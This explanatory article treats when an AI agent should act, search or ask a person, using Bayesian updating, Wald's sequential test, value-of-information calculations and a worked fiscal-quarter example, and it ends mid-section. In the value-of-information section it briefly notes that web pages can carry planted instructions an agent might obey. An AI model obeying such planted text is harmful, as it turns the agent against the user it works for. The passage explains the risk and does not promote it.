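# When an autonomous agent should stop gathering information and ask a human

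## The choice between acting, searching and asking

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model with tools that let it open files, run programs, search the web or send messages, and they work through a task step by step with little supervision. The instructions for such tasks are rarely complete. When an agent lacks information it needs, it has three options. It can stop gathering information and act on its best guess. It can search files, test results or anything else it can reach without a person's help. Or it can ask someone.

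*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for one person in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for the person's answer. Neither question is hard, but the person may be busy for an hour, the time zone may already be in a configuration file, and a wrong guess about the discounts could cost the shop money before anyone notices.

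The theory behind this choice is much older than autonomous agents. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out, for industrial quality control, how an inspector can decide after each tested item whether to test another or stop. Mathematicians later studied this kind of problem as optimal stopping. In the 1990s, researchers began to include people as a source of information. Wang and colleagues cite Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to act or engage its user, and Scerri and colleagues, who in 2002 modelled transfers of control to people whose response times are uncertain.

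### What can be missing

An agent can find some missing information itself. A purchasing agent may not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept, but records of earlier orders may show it. A coding agent that is unsure how a feature should behave may find the answer in the project's tests.

Other facts, and most preferences, exist only in somebody's head. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test made up of such cases. The agent gets a brief and a set of records, but only a simulated operator has the day's notes. The agent has to question the operator, and it does well if it finds the few facts that would change its plan.

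An agent often can't tell which of these two gaps it faces. For example, it may not know whether the old orders include the maximum delivery time. Wang and colleagues therefore give each missing item a probability of being in the records, and every failed search lowers that probability.

An agent can know which flight its user would choose and still not have permission to buy it. People seem to care a good deal about this distinction. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people want AI to take on, often wanted the agent to do most of the work but leave the last step to them. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". An agent does not gain permission by confidently predicting that the user would agree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of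 how its models should behave, requires an agent to stay within the scope it has agreed with its user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. Permission therefore fits awkwardly into a theory that weighs how likely and how bad each outcome would be. It is better treated as a limit on which actions the agent may take than as one more uncertain fact.

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions, but applies them to what a person can contribute to an agent's work. Its "information" category combines private facts and preferences, and its "authority" category covers permission and responsibility. It adds "capabilities", such as creativity or the ability to act in the physical world. These matter for deciding who should do a job, but an agent that lacks them isn't short of information.

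### Questions, approvals and handovers

When an agent turns to a person, it can want quite different things. With a question it wants a fact or a preference, and it keeps the decision. With a request for approval it has already chosen, and the person can let the choice stand or block it. It can also hand over the decision, so that the person chooses. (The word "escalate" is best kept for this last case, though many writers use it for all three.)

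A single message can both ask about a preference and request permission. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user tells the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant replies that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, spend up to $4,000, and pay through the user's saved travel account. The assistant is asking about a preference when it states the flight assumption, which the user can correct, and requesting permission when it states the budget and payment method.

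The designer partly determines how much an agent acts, searches and asks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the roles with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools in each case. A user in the consultant's role tells the agent which strands of the literature deserve a closer look, but may have no way to take over the work. A collaborator can take over at any time, for instance when the agent gets stuck in an endless search for papers. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every step.

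Approvals seem to take the least effort of the three, since a click is enough, but they can easily fail as a check on the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that approval prompts can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. OpenAI worries that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions will teach them to confirm everything automatically. A question about time zones is harder to answer automatically because the user has to name one.

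### Probabilities, losses and stopping rules

Decision theory needs only a few terms to describe the agent's situation. A hypothesis is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the business day follows the shop's local time". The prior is the probability that the agent gives the hypothesis before it looks at some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

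$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose the agent with the sales report starts with a prior of 0.5 for local time and 0.5 for universal time. It then finds local times printed on the shop's old invoices. Say that 60% of shops that count their days in local time print invoices this way, and 20% of shops that use universal time do. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for local time and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for universal time. The two add up to 0.40, the overall probability of finding such invoices, so the posterior for local time is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. There is still a 0.25 probability that the shop uses universal time.

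A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and an option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers and economists more often use utility, where higher is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory recommends an option with the highest expected utility. This is equivalent to choosing an option with the lowest expected loss, because loss is utility with the sign reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has a section on challenges to this standard, but researchers studying when to stop and when to ask mostly take it for granted.

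A stopping rule uses what an agent has seen so far to determine whether the agent should keep gathering information or stop. If the agent can ask a person, the rule must also determine whether the agent should act or ask once it stops.

It is hard to find a good stopping rule by reasoning forward, because the value of continuing depends on what the agent will do later. Backward induction starts from the last decision and works back. For example, suppose a seller has three days to sell a house. Each day brings one offer, of 100 or 200 with equal probability. A refused offer is gone, and each further day of advertising costs 10. On the third day the seller has to accept whatever comes, which is 150 on average. Refusing an offer on the second day is therefore worth 150 − 10 = 140, so the seller should refuse 100 and accept 200. That makes the second day worth (200 + 140) / 2 = 170 before its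 offer arrives, so refusing an offer on the first day is worth 170 − 10 = 160. The seller should therefore accept only 200 on the first two days and either offer on the third.

### Fiscal or calendar quarters

We can compare the parts of the theory using one example with the same numbers throughout. An agent has to write a report on a company's "quarterly" figures, but the request doesn't specify whether this means fiscal or calendar quarters. The company's financial year ends in March, so its first fiscal quarter runs from April to June, while the first calendar quarter runs from January to March. From the context, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to fiscal quarters and 0.3 to calendar quarters.

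A report with the wrong quarters wastes 100 units, which could be dollars or minutes of somebody's time. Asking the person who wants the report takes 10 units and settles the right convention for certain. Reading an old report on file takes 2 units and indicates the right convention with probability 0.8, independently of the other old reports.

If the agent guesses now, it should guess fiscal. It then loses nothing with probability 0.7 and 100 with probability 0.3:

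$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 100 = 30.$$

Guessing calendar has an expected loss of 70. Asking has a loss of 10 whatever the answer is. The agent should therefore ask rather than guess, which leaves it 20 better off on average. It is much less clear whether the agent should read old reports first. Reading one incurs a fifth of the loss of asking, but a report is misleading one time in five, and two reports can conflict.

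Real cases are messier. Old reports tend to copy one another's mistakes, the person may answer late or misunderstand the question, and the 0.7 is only as reliable as the model that produced it. The mix-up is realistic, though. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) gave AI agents 500 questions about company figures and a financial database to search. The best set-up made 46 errors, 29 of them from confusion over periods. One question asked about the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. The agent looked under 2023, but the database files that year under 2022, the year in which it began. Kim and Huang, who work for the company that sells the database, attribute most of these errors to conventions missing from its documentation. The agents should therefore have been able to look up the missing information, and they had nobody to ask in any case.

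### Why "ask when unsure" is not yet a rule

Developers' instructions to agents about asking often come down to "ask when unsure". A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to seek clarification before acting if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but counts asking more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify what an agent should do when it gives one interpretation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3.

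Longer instructions have the same problem. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) includes one prompt to clarify every ambiguity and another to clarify only genuine ones. Under the second prompt, the model should not ask about anything that has "a clear conventional default", but it should also not silently assume the most familiar reading. These two instructions conflict in the case of the quarterly figures. Fiscal quarters are the likelier reading, and perhaps even the conventional one, but guessing that reading still carries an expected loss of 30.

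The choice there depends on the loss of 100 from a wrong guess, which the word "unsure" leaves out. Suppose the report is a rough draft and using the wrong quarters would mean a loss of only 20. The agent is as unsure as before, but guessing now has an expected loss of 6, which is less than the loss of 10 from asking. If asking and guessing are the only options, the agent should guess once its probability for the likelier reading exceeds 1 − 10/100 = 0.9 in the original case, and 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 for the draft. So no single confidence threshold can be right for both. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of existing methods in *Value of Information*, saying that they either rely on "brittle confidence thresholds" that need tuning for each task or ignore differences in the stakes.

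*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent call in a human if its chance of success falls below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The last two conditions account for the stakes, though rather coarsely, but the success threshold is the same for a draft as for a regulatory filing.

The rule also leaves out the value of the person's time. If the person with the answer is busy with something important and interrupting them carries a loss of 40, the agent with the quarterly figures should guess, because guessing carries a loss of only 30. Some businesses already adjust for this. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents hand cases to staff according to thresholds that the company can change when staffing is tight. They also prove that the agent's degree of doubt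 can't settle the choice by itself. If the agent has other jobs to get on with, for instance, it may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive in the meantime.

A rule that tells an agent to ask when it is unsure also won't help if the agent should be unsure but isn't. *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, includes a question about General Electric's revenues. The answer is $67.95 billion if it includes revenue that the company books over time, as it does for services, and $26.79 billion if it covers only revenue booked at a single moment. The models gave one figure without asking which was meant, and none of them ever identified what needed clarifying in ambiguities of this type.

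Finally, the rule "ask when unsure" leaves out searching. An agent that asks at the first doubt incurs a cost of 10 without opening any of the old reports, which cost 2 each. An agent that reads first has spent the same 10 after five reports, and it may still have the wrong quarters.

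## Sequential tests and the option to ask

How many old reports the agent should read depends on what it finds in the first few. If the first three all use fiscal quarters, a fourth will hardly matter, but if they conflict, a fourth may be well worth reading. A number fixed in advance will be too high in some cases and too low in others. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain made a similar complaint about weapons tests. The standard procedure for comparing two projectiles required a fixed number of firings, perhaps 1,000, although an experienced officer could often tell after a few hundred that one design was better. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, both wartime analysts, could not find a better procedure and took the problem to Abraham Wald. His answer, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), appeared in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

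### Wald's test

The test chooses between two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, each of which has to specify how probable every possible observation is. After each observation, the tester divides its probability under $H_1$ by its probability under $H_0$. This likelihood ratio is above 1 if the observation favours $H_1$ and below 1 if it favours $H_0$. The ratios of successive observations multiply, so it is convenient to take logarithms and keep a running total:

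$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}.$$

Here $f_1(x_i)$ and $f_0(x_i)$ are the probabilities of the $i$-th observation under $H_1$ and $H_0$. The tester keeps sampling while $\Lambda_n$ lies between a lower limit, $\log B$, and an upper limit, $\log A$. The tester accepts $H_1$ if $\Lambda_n \geq \log A$ and $H_0$ if $\Lambda_n \leq \log B$.

The limits depend on how many errors the tester will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ the probability of accepting $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true. Wald's limits are

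$$A \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

They follow from the fact that any run of observations ending at the upper limit is at least $A$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, so the same is true of all such runs taken together. Their total probability is $1-\beta$ under $H_1$ and $\alpha$ under $H_0$, so $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. A similar argument gives an inequality for the lower limit. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, shows that these inequalities become equations if the running ratio always lands exactly on a limit. Usually it jumps past the limit, and the test then tends to make fewer errors than the tester allowed for.

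Suppose that each observation points to the right hypothesis with probability 0.8, as the old reports do in the running example, and that both error rates should be at most 5%. Then $A$ = 0.95/0.05 = 19 and $B$ = 1/19. Each observation multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4 or by 1/4, so the ratio depends only on how many more observations favor one hypothesis than the other. A lead of two gives a ratio of 16 or 1/16, which falls just short of the threshold, so the test stops when the lead reaches three and the ratio is 64 or 1/64.

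With even prior odds, a ratio of 64 means a posterior of 64/65. The test is therefore wrong one time in 65, or about 1.5%, well below the 5% allowed. Another result of Wald's gives the test's average length. It states that the average final lead equals the average number of observations multiplied by the average gain per observation. The true hypothesis gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per observation on average. It finishes three ahead with probability 64/65 and three behind with probability 1/65, so its average final lead is 2.91. The test therefore takes 2.91/0.6 = 4.85 observations on average.

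For evidence of any kind, Wald's approximation to the average length when $H_1$ is true is

$$E[N \mid H_1] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\log A + \beta \log B}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio of a single observation under $H_1$. This gives only 3.2 observations in our case. The formula assumes that the ratio stops at exactly 19, whereas it actually has to reach 64.

The number of observations also varies a good deal around the average. The test stops after three observations 52% of the time, but about 5% of the time it needs more than nine. A majority vote with the number of observations fixed in advance needs about twice the SPRT's average for similar accuracy. It is wrong 2.0% of the time with nine observations and 1.2% with eleven. The gap can be wider. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, study a system that puts a yes-or-no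 question to several language models, which differ in price, speed and accuracy. When each answer carries very little information, the best plan fixed in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential one.

### Why no other test is faster

Wald suspected that no test could do better on average, and three years later he and Wolfowitz proved it. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) shows that the SPRT needs no more observations on average than any other test whose two error rates are no higher, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test cannot finish sooner on average under $H_0$ even if it takes longer under $H_1$.

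The theorem concerns only averages, so a fixed-size test may still be the better choice for somebody with a hard deadline. It also assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, and that this distribution is one of the two the tester wrote down. This last assumption matters a lot in practice. Suppose the old reports are no better than coin tosses, but the agent believes each is right with probability 0.8. One side will still reach a lead of three, after nine reports on average, and the agent will then be 98.5% confident in a conclusion that has an even chance of being wrong.

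### From error rates to losses

Someone using Wald's test has to choose the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An agent that knows the loss from a mistake and the loss from a search doesn't need to choose them, because those losses determine where it should stop. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) treated the problem this way in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. At each stage, the decision maker can either stop and take one of several actions or make another observation, and both observations and wrong actions carry a loss. They characterised the best policy in general and solved the case of two actions explicitly.

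For two hypotheses the two approaches fit together neatly. Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so two limits on the likelihood ratio amount to two limits on the posterior. Let $p$ be the agent's current probability for fiscal quarters, $L$ the loss from using the wrong ones and $c$ the cost of reading a report. The lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve from here on is

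$$V(p) = \min\{\,L\min(p,\,1-p),\; c + E[V(p')]\,\},$$

where $p'$ is its probability after the next report. The first term is the expected loss from acting now on the likelier hypothesis. The second is the cost of reading one more report and then continuing in the best way.

We can try this with the running example's numbers, but with even starting odds and nobody to ask. By symmetry, the agent should read until one convention leads by a certain amount, and we only need to find that amount.

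| Lead at which the agent stops | Average number of reports read | Chance of error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 22.00 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 5.9% | 11.76 |
| 3 | 4.85 | 1.5% | 11.23 |
| 4 | 6.61 | 0.4% | 13.62 |

A lead of three is best again, but this time it follows from the costs of 100 and 2 instead of a required 5% error rate.

There is just one limit on each side because the beliefs at which any given final action is best form a single unbroken range. Suppose the agent should stop and use fiscal quarters at two values of $p$, and take a third value between them. An agent at the middle value could think of itself as being at one of the outer two, depending on a coin toss it hasn't seen. Seeing the coin could not hurt it, but it would stop and use fiscal quarters either way, so it should do so without seeing the coin. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions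 of Sequential Decision Problems*, describe a property of this kind as the basis of their earlier proof.

### Asking without searching

Now add a person who will give the right answer at a flat cost $k$. If there is nothing to search, the earlier comparison of asking with guessing applies, and the agent should ask when

$$L \min(p,\,1-p) > k.$$

With $L$ = 100 and $k$ = 10, the limits are the 0.9 found earlier and its mirror image, 0.1.

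C. K. Chow worked out this rule for pattern-recognition machines that can "reject" an unclear case instead of classifying it, and extended it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, Chow's machine rejects a case when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Economists arrive at the same condition. In *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a test that fully reveals the truth carries a loss of $\kappa$, so the test is worth running only if the decision maker's belief lies between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$.

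A modern version applies to language models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that makes a prediction and then either carries it out or hands the decision to a person. It should hand over when its probability of being right is below

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w},$$

where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's labour and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's work, the threshold is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

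### Adding search

If the agent can also read old reports, it has four options: use fiscal quarters, use calendar quarters, ask, or read another report. The equation gains one term:

$$V(p) = \min\{\,L\min(p,\,1-p),\; k,\; c + E[V(p')]\,\}.$$

When the agent is very unsure, it should ask without searching first. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the best option changes from acting to searching, then to asking, then back to searching, and then back to acting. In the running example, the agent should ask if $p$ is between 0.32 and 0.68, search if it is between 0.05 and 0.32 or between 0.68 and 0.95, and act otherwise.

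This is because a search only helps if it might change what the agent does next. Without search, the agent is indifferent between asking and acting at $p$ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.9. Near those points, a report or two can change its choice. At $p$ = 0.5, the agent is far from both. One report would move it to 0.8 or 0.2, where it would still rather ask than guess, and reaching a safe guess would take so many reports that asking is better.

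The same reasoning applies when the agent has more than two actions to choose from. Araman and Caldentey (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems*, analyse experiments that precede a choice from any finite set of actions, and asking a human can be one of those actions. They show that when each experiment reveals little, the problem separates into a collection of two-action problems.

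### The quarterly figures solved

The agent begins with a probability of 0.70 for fiscal quarters. That is just inside the range for searching, so it should open an old report. The chance that it finds fiscal quarters there is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and that finding would raise its probability for fiscal quarters to 0.903. If it finds calendar quarters instead, that probability falls to 0.368.

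At 0.368 it should ask. Asking costs 10, while reading on and then choosing as well as possible would cost 10.36.

At 0.903, the agent should read a second report. Acting has an expected loss of 9.68, slightly less than asking, but reading is better than both. With probability 0.742, the second report also shows fiscal quarters, which takes the agent to 0.974. It should then act, because acting has an expected loss of 2.61, compared with 3.92 for reading on. With probability 0.258, the second report conflicts with the first and the agent returns to 0.70.

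This gives two equations:

$$V(0.70) = 2 + 0.62\,V(0.903) + 0.38 \times 10,$$

$$V(0.903) = 2 + 0.742 \times 2.61 + 0.258\,V(0.70).$$

The solution is $V(0.903)$ = 6.47 and $V(0.70)$ = 9.81.

The agent should keep reading until either fiscal quarters lead by two reports, in which case it uses them, or calendar quarters lead by one, in which case it asks. It never adopts calendar quarters without asking. On average it reads 1.93 reports. It asks 45% of the time and uses the wrong quarters 1.4% of the time. The expected cost of 9.81 consists of 3.86 for reading, 4.52 for asking and 1.43 for mistakes.

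That is a very small improvement. Asking at once has an expected loss of 10, and an agent with nobody to ask could use old reports alone for an expected loss of 10.06. Only guessing immediately, with an expected loss of 30, is much worse. Even the small improvement disappears if each report is right 79% of the time instead of 80%, in which case the agent should ask at once. The more elaborate policy mainly spares the person more than half of the questions, and whether that is worth the trouble depends on whether 10 was an accurate loss to assign to a question.

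Reading is valuable because the agent can act differently at 0.903 and at 0.368. The agent can't expect reading to make fiscal quarters more probable, since the average of the two possible posteriors is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70, the probability the agent started with. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves the same thing in a related model and makes a comparison with shares, where an option can be valuable even if the share price has no tendency to rise. The saving comes from being able to read a second report, so a calculation that covered only the next report would leave it out.

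### When questions become cheaper or dearer

The table shows how the ranges move with the cost of a question. Everything else stays as before.

| Cost of asking | Ask if $p$ is between | Search if $p$ is between | Act otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 and 0.97 | never | yes |
| 5 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.04 and 0.09, or 0.91 and 0.96 | yes |
| 10 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.05 and 0.32, or 0.68 and 0.95 | yes |
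| 12 | never | 0.05 and 0.95 | yes |

The agent should never read a report if a question costs less than about 3.45. At a cost of 3, for example, a question still costs more than a report, but it settles the matter, while a report may be wrong. The agent should never ask if a question costs more than 11.23, because that is the cost of settling the matter by reading alone, starting from even odds (the best row in the earlier table).

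An agent that starts at 0.70 should ask at once if a question costs less than 9.65. If it costs more than 10.56, the agent should rely on the reports and never ask. In the narrow range between the two, it should read the reports first and keep the option to ask.

People also give wrong answers, which raises the effective cost of asking. In Shaikh's model, a small language model can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer. Handing over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$, where $\gamma$ is the price of the stronger model and $q$ is its probability of being right. Suppose the person who wants the quarterly figures names the wrong convention 2% of the time. These errors add as much to the cost of asking as reading an old report would, bringing it to 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 12. At that cost, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

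The ranges are different in Shaikh's model because the small model's belief is about its own chance of success, not about which of two answers is right. Each step has a single threshold, and the small model hands over if its belief is below that threshold and keeps going if it is above.

Correlated evidence can also change the solution. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) points out that tests of the same thing often go wrong together, which reduces the benefit of further tests. If the second old report was copied from the first, it can't move the agent's belief beyond 0.903. Reading one report and then acting or asking costs 11.80 on average, so the agent should ask at once. Several reports from the same template may provide only as much evidence as one.

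### Repeated samples from a language model

An agent can also "search" by putting the same question to its own model several times. Language models answer with some randomness, so repeated attempts can differ, and taking the most frequent answer often improves accuracy. This technique, called self-consistency, typically uses 40 or 64 attempts however easy the question is. Like the tests the Navy captain complained about, it fixes the number of trials in advance, so it can continue after the answer is already clear.

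*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's test to stop sampling a model's answers earlier. The program counts the two most frequent answers so far and compares two hypotheses: that the model gives both equally often, or that it gives the leading one slightly more often. It stops as soon as the counts favour either hypothesis enough. On competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort scored 90% with this rule, the same as with 40 attempts, and used 85% fewer tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model at low effort lost 1.5 percentage points and used 86% fewer tokens.

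Wald's guarantee accounts for only part of these savings. Lee and colleagues also set $\beta$ close to $1-\alpha$, which puts both of Wald's limits close to 1, so the program gives up after only weak evidence that no answer dominates. They justify this by arguing that the leading answer is usually wrong in such cases anyway. That seems reasonable if the program has to answer, but an agent that can ask someone would do better to treat the lack of a dominant answer as a reason to consider asking.

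Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, further reduce the number of attempts by taking into account how consistent the model was on earlier questions. When there are only two possible answers, their rule is to stop once one answer leads the other by a set number of attempts. For a model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time and a required confidence of 95%, that lead is three, the same as in Wald's test above.

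Stopping rules can also end debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one of the three debating models also score the debaters' agreement after each round, and fed the scores into an SPRT. The test worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average and took about 4 model calls, compared with 15 for a fixed five rounds. Accuracy was 97% instead of 99%, a difference small enough to be chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the test ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions and used 32 calls. The debaters agreed almost completely whether they were right (an average score of about 0.93) or wrong (0.95), so agreement was no evidence of correctness and the SPRT almost never had grounds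 to stop. A simple vote among the three models, with no debate, took three calls and was about as accurate as any other method on both sets.

Successive rounds of a debate aren't independent either, because each debater has seen the others' earlier answers. In Morandi's simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between one round's score and the next raised the error rates from under 2% to around 7%, above the 5% limit that the test should guarantee.

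Lee and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both assume that repeated attempts by a single model are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is about right for a given model and question, since no attempt sees any other. But the tests identify the answer the model gives most often, which may not be correct. Their error rates therefore measure how often they misidentify the model's most common answer, rather than how often they give the agent a wrong answer.

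The value of repeated answers from the same model depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt at every question, three matching answers leave an error rate of about 1.5%. But it might always be right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstands them in the same way each time. Then the error rate stays at 20% however many answers match. Real models lie between these extremes, so an agent that treats its own repeated answers as independent evidence will tend to be overconfident.

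It gets worse if the missing information is a preference that nobody wrote down. Suppose the agent has no old reports and asks its model a hundred times whether "quarterly" means fiscal or calendar quarters. The model sees the same request whichever the person had in mind, so each answer is equally probable in both cases:

$$\frac{P(\text{the model answers "fiscal"} \mid \text{the person meant fiscal})}{P(\text{the model answers "fiscal"} \mid \text{the person meant calendar})} = 1.$$

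The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the running total doesn't change. The hundred answers may show the agent how strongly its model leans towards fiscal quarters, which could be where the 0.7 came from, but they can't raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.9. The agent still has to choose between guessing, with an expected loss of 30, and asking, with a loss of 10.

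## What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much an agent's expected loss falls if it decides after learning something instead of before, not counting what it takes to learn it. By this measure, one answer from the person who wants the report is worth more to the agent than a hundred answers from its own model. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in 1966. Dong and colleagues built a language-model agent on this calculation and cite both works.

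### Perfect and imperfect information

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know, and $L(a,\theta)$ for the loss from action $a$ when $\theta$ is the truth. An agent that acts now has to pick the action with the lowest average loss. An agent that first learns $\theta$ for certain can pick the best action for each case separately. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between the two:

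$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] - E\big[\min_a L(a,\theta)\big].$$

For the quarterly figures, the first term is 30, the expected loss from guessing fiscal. The second is 0, because an agent that knew the convention would never use the wrong one. Perfect information is therefore worth 30, and no source of information about the quarters could be worth more. Asking provides perfect information for 10.

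Most evidence is imperfect. The expected value of sample information has the same form, but the agent sees some evidence $y$ instead of the truth:

$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] - E_y\big[\min_a E[L(a,\theta) \mid y]\big].$$

The agent needs this number before it has seen $y$, so it has to consider each possible result, how probable it is, and what it would do next. Suppose there is nobody to ask. With probability 0.62, an old report shows fiscal quarters, and the agent uses them with an expected loss of 9.68. With probability 0.38, the report shows calendar quarters, and the agent switches to those with an expected loss of 36.84. The average loss is 20, so the report is worth 30 − 20 = 10 and costs 2.

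All of that 10 comes from one of the two results. Lecture notes from Linköping University define the value of a single result by comparing the action the agent would have taken anyway with the one that looks best given that result. If the old report shows fiscal quarters, these are the same action and the result is worth nothing. If it shows calendar quarters, staying with fiscal would have an expected loss of 63.16, and switching reduces that loss by 26.32. The report shows calendar quarters 38% of the time, so the average saving is 0.38 × 26.32 = 10.

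The same formula applies to a batch of reports. Linköping University's *Meeting 12* defines the net gain from a sample of fixed size as the value of the whole sample minus its cost, and the best size is the one with the largest net gain. Two old reports are worth 16.4, three 19.6, four 22.7 and five 24.2. Each report costs 2, so four is the best number, and the agent's total expected cost is then 15.33. An agent that decides after each report whether to open another lowers this to 10.06, mostly because it can stop when the first few agree.

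### Why free information cannot hurt

An old report is worth 10 even though it is wrong one time in five. More generally, free evidence can't have a negative expected value, however unreliable it is, for an agent that uses it properly. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. In terms of losses it comes down to one inequality:

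$$\min_a \sum_y P(y)\,E[L(a,\theta)\mid y] \;\ge\; \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a E[L(a,\theta)\mid y].$$

An agent can choose an action before seeing a result, or see the result and then choose. If it sees the result first, it can still ignore it and take the action it would have chosen otherwise, so it can't expect to do worse. The information has no value if the same action is best whatever the result, and positive value otherwise.

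Frank Ramsey sketched a version of Good's argument in the 1920s, in notes he never published. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another early but neglected argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem concerns averages, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so a particular piece of evidence can still do harm. If the person meant fiscal quarters, there is a one-in-five chance that the first old report shows calendar quarters, in which case an agent that reads only that report will switch from the right convention to the wrong one.

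Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes that finding something out does not change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A software agent makes the same mistake if it tests whether a payment will go through by sending it. Other people can also break this condition, so the theorem is reliable only for a lone decision-maker. If a purchasing agent asks a supplier how soon it can deliver, the supplier may guess that the buyer is in a hurry and raise the price.

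The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should decline the experiment. Language models face a similar problem because web pages can contain planted instructions. An agent that might obey them has a good reason not to open the page, even if opening it takes no time or money.

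Finally, the proof depends on which decision theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected you to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the state of the world, recommends taking only the closed box. But if you followed it, you would turn down a free look inside. You would know that after looking you would take both the box and the $1,000, whatever you saw, and this would be evidence that the box is empty. Given exceptions like these, Schwarz calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021).

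### Uncertainty that isn't worth resolving

Every question takes some of a person's time, so the agent has to know which ones are worth asking. A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does.

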